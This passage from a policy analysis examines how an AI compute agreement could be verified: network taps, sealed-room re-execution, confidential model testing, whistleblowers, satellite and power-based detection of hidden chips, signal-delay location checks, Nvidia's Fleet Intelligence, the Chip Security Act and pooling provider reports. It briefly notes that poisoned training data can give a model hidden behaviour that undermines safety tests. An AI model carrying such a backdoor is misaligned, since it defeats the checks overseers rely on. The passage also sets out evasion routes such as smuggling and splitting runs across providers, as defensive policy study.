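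Both designs instead let each side watch the other's equipment through optical splitters, which copy the light in a glass fibre into a second fibre. A splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the idea to a gateway on a data centre's outside links. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the processor is sending nothing else. The operator's device delays and resends the messages to stop the processor from signalling through their timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that they arrive unchanged.

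The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical fields of network packets, such as connection numbers. It overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose those numbers could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result alone. For example, if one picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the digits differ.

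Cankaya's system overview extends the principle to the sealed room. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer from a different supply chain. All three computers receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated to trust, so a much simpler device supervises them. It gives the fast chips the recorded prompt but withholds the recorded reply, so even a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

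Neither design protects against a cable or radio link that bypasses the taps, so both rely on guards and physical inspection. The gateway still needs practical testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server for the model, one gateway and one server for checking. In April 2026, Cankaya still listed demonstrations and pilots of network taps as future work.

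### Testing a model without taking its weights

A true record of which model ran does not show whether that model has a forbidden capability. The verifier has to test the model, but the operator will not hand over weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the operator ran the test itself, it could cheat, or train the model on the questions afterwards.

Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that a verifier and an operator both guard, for different reasons. The verifier supplies and runs the computers and brings in the questions. The operator brings in the model and controls the building, where it blocks radio signals, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information goes out. A list of 1,000 right or wrong answers contains 1,000 bits, whereas a model of a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 16 trillion, so the operator can allow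 a detailed result without risking a leak of the model.

An operator could submit a harmless model for testing and serve a dangerous one, so the verifier must also check that the tested weights have the same hash as the weights that the sealed room used to reproduce the cluster's replies. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious training data can give a model hidden behaviour that undermines safety tests, so passing them is weaker evidence of safety if nobody has checked the training.

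Confidential computing could in principle replace the guarded building. The chip would run only a test program that both sides had approved, and would sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot covered model testing but not the taps or re-execution that would show where a model had run. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions of the technology.

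Fixed tests reveal the least about the model, but their designers must anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on suspicious results, but they then learn more about the model and may remember it. If AI auditors become reliable enough, they could do the same follow-up, and their memory could be wiped afterwards.

Re-execution also requires the operator to keep customers' prompts that it might otherwise delete, but some AI companies promise certain customers not to retain any. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data, who would only have to assert that they had followed the rule. A forbidden project would then need the help of a great many small customers, and the verifier would check the identities of a sample of them.

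### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Any one layer, if complete, should be enough to verify an agreement, so verification could still work if another layer failed. The middle column of the table shows how each layer applies to separation.

| Layer | Use for a separation rule | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what ran on which chip | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
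| Network taps | Evidence that separated workloads exchanged data | Unsolved problems, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors, with re-execution | Evidence of undeclared work on known chips | Unsolved problems, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who ran or moved a workload | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
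| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Simple and familiar, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Secret orders and hidden clusters | Familiar, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. They also designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. The night customer could pass the model clause's limit of 10²³ FLOP with far less, using 1,500 chips for less than a week. A drafter who sets a low limit therefore cannot assume that all six layers would work, even when they are finished.

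### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 such people but only 10% with ten. An operator hiding a violation would choose a small, loyal group. AI systems that take over engineering work could make that group even smaller.

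Breaking a separation rule may take fewer people than building a model, but those people leave traces that colleagues can notice. A technician may have connected two clusters, or an administrator may have given one login access to both. Interviewers should ask such staff separately who moved chips, who approved the change and which jobs ran afterwards. They do not need to ask about the model's design, and an agreed list of questions would reassure the operator.

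An operator that watches its employees could identify anyone who contacted the verifier. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all relevant employees regularly visit the verifier's office for the same length of time. During a visit, an employee could read the operator's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer and say whether they were correct. The verifier would not see the text of the declarations, and the operator's representative would not see the employee's screen. Rewards could encourage employees to report false declarations, and paying only for confirmed reports would discourage false accusations.

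### Ambiguous findings

If technical errors cause one accurate record in 1,000 to fail re-execution, 299 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one such failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 3%. A single mismatch therefore proves a breach only after the verifier has ruled out such errors.

Cankaya warns that inspections lose their deterrent effect if an operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every software fault as cheating. He recommends running the system before the agreement takes effect to learn which faults occur and why. The parties should also limit the number of faults they will tolerate, because each deliberate failure of a device can leak one bit of information.

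Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. For a failed re-run in the serving cluster, a drafter could turn these into a fixed sequence:

1. The sealed room repeats the calculation on different hardware, which should reveal a faulty chip.
2. The operator has 24 hours to supply missing logs or correct the manifest.
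3. The verifier checks several hundred more records from the same chips and period.
4. If the mismatches continue, the operator suspends those chips while the verifier interviews staff and inspects the cables.
5. The regulator decides on a penalty, and treats missing data as a violation in itself.

The 24-hour deadline is only an example, but any deadline should be much shorter than the time a forbidden run would take. The extra records in the third step matter most because they help distinguish accidental errors, which should remain rare in a larger sample, from a false declaration, which should produce more mismatches.

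Even a confirmed breach may not show whether the operator or its tenant was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to report violations that it could reasonably be expected to notice. If the night customer had disguised its training and the operator reported it promptly, the customer would probably be to blame. If the operator's records showed the training and the operator did not report it, the regulator could hold both responsible.

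## Finding compute outside the rule

Suppose the operator of the 2,000-chip cluster keeps the chatbot and the training runs on separate servers, the records match the network traffic, and the declared work accounts for the chips' time. An inspector can then conclude that nobody did forbidden training in that building, but the night customer may still have done it somewhere else, on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

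*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored sites compliant, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. The eight published proposals it compares focus most on monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls.

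### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit changes little at a monitored site, because inspectors check each chip. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

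Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which leave fewer traces because they need less cooling, power and staff, and which look like more of the ordinary buildings around them. If all new chips go to monitored sites, the verifier has to search only for chips made before the agreement. But any chips the search misses become more dangerous over time. If AI methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, 1,000 hidden chips could achieve after three years what would have taken 27,000 at the start.

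This ranking seems right, although Koopmanschap and Barten may be too optimistic about monitored sites. They assume the monitoring works, but the accounting method Baker and colleagues describe can miss a small share of a known site's computing. A lower limit therefore weakens checks at monitored sites too. Inspectors can still switch off a chip they distrust if they know where it is. The analysis also covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether gaming cards could be enough for a violation.

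### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 3 million. It had traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

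The 15% figure comes from a project that looked only for large sites and confirmed them with permits, company documents and satellite images, so a broader search would find more. The 78% figure concerns ownership, and a verifier who knows that a cloud company owns 500,000 chips still does not know which buildings they are in.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure, which is a judgement rather than a count, as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. A million chips would also fill 62,500 sites at the draft agreement's 16-chip limit.

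### What a satellite can see

The table shows how the outward signs become weaker for smaller data centres. The power figures assume 1 kW per chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, and the times assume that H100s run at half their 16-bit speed.

| H100s | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | 2.3 days |
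| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 23 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 7.6 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is suspicious. But 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units like those on the container, so those are less suspicious.

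Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the draft agreement's 16-chip limit. The figure rests on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program's detection threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Even a threshold of 3.2 MW would be 200 times the 16-chip limit. The detection rate also does not measure how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres, which matters to anyone who has to inspect the sites it flags.

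Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. But the same research estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. A foreign verifier would need the local power company's cooperation to get the records, but could use satellites without anyone's permission.

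These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. They also say that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

Whether a satellite search is good enough depends mainly on the limit it has to enforce. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The number of H100s needed to reach a given total within a year is:

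chips = total FLOP ÷ (0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 31.6 million seconds)

Performing 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes about 63 chips, 10²⁵ takes 630 and 10²⁷ takes 63,000. A satellite could probably find a single site large enough to break the 10²⁷ limit in a year, but not one just large enough to break either of the lower two. The dividing line is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 chips can perform in a year. A drafter who chooses a lower limit has to rely on registers, informants and intelligence work.

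### How chips leave the records

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. It would be easy to maintain if manufacturers sold directly to data centres, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses government records, trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. Chinese universities buy some directly, and others arrive through Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the largest category involves shell companies and other opaque ownership. The purchases by Chinese institutions that Kondi documented between July 2025 and January 2026 totaled only 56 chips, worth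 $1.7 million, but that is still more than three times the 16-chip limit.

Estimates of the total are much higher. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia says that diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Both claims can be true, because court cases include only detected smuggling. The estimate Tavenner cites depends on a statistical guess about how much goes undetected, and Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher she interviewed, says it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%.

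Owners sometimes reveal hidden chips by leaving monitoring pages open to the internet. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through such pages at Chinese network addresses, including 32 B300s, a recent model that needs a US licence for export to China. Lava warned that a Chinese address does not prove a chip is in China, since traffic can pass through the country on its way to a machine elsewhere.

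A finished model may also contain evidence of the hardware used to train it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes a method from the research group UnemploymentLabs. Training starts from random weights, and a chip divides the work of generating them among its cores, so the resulting pattern depends on the number of cores. The H100's generation has 132, and the next has 148 or 152. The researchers say this pattern survives in several published Chinese models and points to the newer chips. The method does not show where the chips were or who owned them. It also works only after training is over, and it needs the model's weights, which a secret project would be unlikely to publish.

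### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry can record where a chip should be, but someone has to check that it is there. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, favours a method that measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
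2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.
4. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the area.

Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Helsinki receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

200,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 400 km

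The chip cannot be in China, but it could be in Saint Petersburg, about 300 km away. A reply within 2 milliseconds would also rule out Saint Petersburg. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so it is hard to make a distant chip appear close. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as harder to spoof than GPS, though much less precise.

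A slow reply, by contrast, proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that does not reply could be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off for repairs. The test also locates the secret key rather than the chip, so it fails if someone copies the key onto another device.

CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all four criteria. In over 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did, but the researchers would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results. They recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and having an independent organisation run the servers. They think signal delay would produce leads and raise smugglers'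 costs, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

Measuring signal delay is of limited use for enforcing a separation rule. It can help confirm that registered chips are still in the declared country, which makes it harder to move them to a secret site abroad. But it cannot distinguish a training hall from a serving hall next door, or find a chip that was never registered.

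### Nvidia's software and its critics

Nvidia has built a version of this method. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

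The tool is a program on the customer's servers that sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with the H100's generation and the two after it, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. A verifier would therefore have less reason to trust a report about an H100. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how it will establish locations during audits. It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia makes money from the customers it would be checking, a conflict of interest that CSET's independent organisation would avoid.

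Critics doubt that tracking is worthwhile. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in data centres with many layers of ownership. It adds that a chip in Singapore could serve an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which.

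The objection about scale is the weaker of the two, because a regulator does not need to follow chips in real time. An occasional check is enough to notice that one has left the country. The objection about users is correct, and it applies directly to separation rules. Even with perfect location data, a regulator would still need customer checks and some way of identifying the workload. The tool may also be hard to sell abroad, given the Chinese regulator's earlier accusations about backdoors.

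### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under its central provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

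The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as a periodic audit at the approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks, which are the strictest. The Commerce Department would choose among them. The committee's version would also make chip manufacturers report credible information about diversion and would direct the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

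These options differ greatly in strength, and a statement from a company under suspicion is the weakest. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise inspections, so an owner could prepare for each visit. This is fair, although the Commerce Department could presumably order unannounced audits under the same wording.

The provision applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. As worded, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad that are never re-exported or transferred. The law would therefore help bring new chips under monitoring, but would do much less to find hidden ones.

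The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence later that month makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

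By the start of December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland did not name her sources, and Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the act's chances were good. If it became law that month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips remotely, which location checks cannot detect.

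### Work split among several providers

People can also evade a rule without hiding any chips. Suppose a customer divides a run of 10²³ FLOP among ten cloud companies in different countries. Each company sees a legitimate tenant with a modest job, and an inspector could visit all ten data centres without finding a violation. Banks have the same problem when customers split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

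Slow links between providers only partly hinder splitting training across them, because some training methods need machines to communicate only rarely, and designs like *FlexOlmo* have parts that train separately. The November export rule apparently does not add up the capacity of unconnected data centres that serve the same customer.

A regulator could respond by pooling providers' reports of who their customers were, how much computing each customer used and when. The regulator would add up the figures for each customer and investigate totals above the limit. The total alone would not prove a violation, since a large company may have dozens of unrelated small jobs. Matching start dates or regular exchanges of data between the sites would strengthen the case.

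Much depends on the size of the smallest customer that providers must report. The table assumes H100s run at half their 16-bit speed and cost $2 per chip-hour.

| Providers report customers above | Rental bill at that level | Providers needed to keep a run of 10²³ FLOP out of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $11,000 | About 10 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | $1,100 | About 100 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $110 | About 1,000 |

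Few customers could manage contracts with 100 providers without attracting attention, so a reporting level of 10²¹ FLOP might be enough for this limit. But it would put everyone who spends $1,100 on computing, including university students and small companies, into a government file. The file would show when the largest customers were training and on what scale. Competitors would pay for that information, and thieves and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to try to steal the file.

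Providers could reveal less about their customers by replacing each customer's name with a code. The regulator would add up the computing under each code and ask for the name only if the total exceeded the limit. All the providers would have to calculate the codes with the same secret key. Without a secret key, anyone could run a company register through the formula and see which names matched. An independent body could hold the key and calculate the codes for the providers.

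But a customer that rents through five subsidiaries would appear under five codes unless the providers first identified its ultimate owner and based the code on that. Resellers would have to pass on the identity of the tenant who uses the chips. The reports also have to cover enough of the market. If three of the ten providers are in countries that do not take part, the regulator sees only 7 × 10²² FLOP of the run, which is below the limit, so it has no reason to ask for a name.
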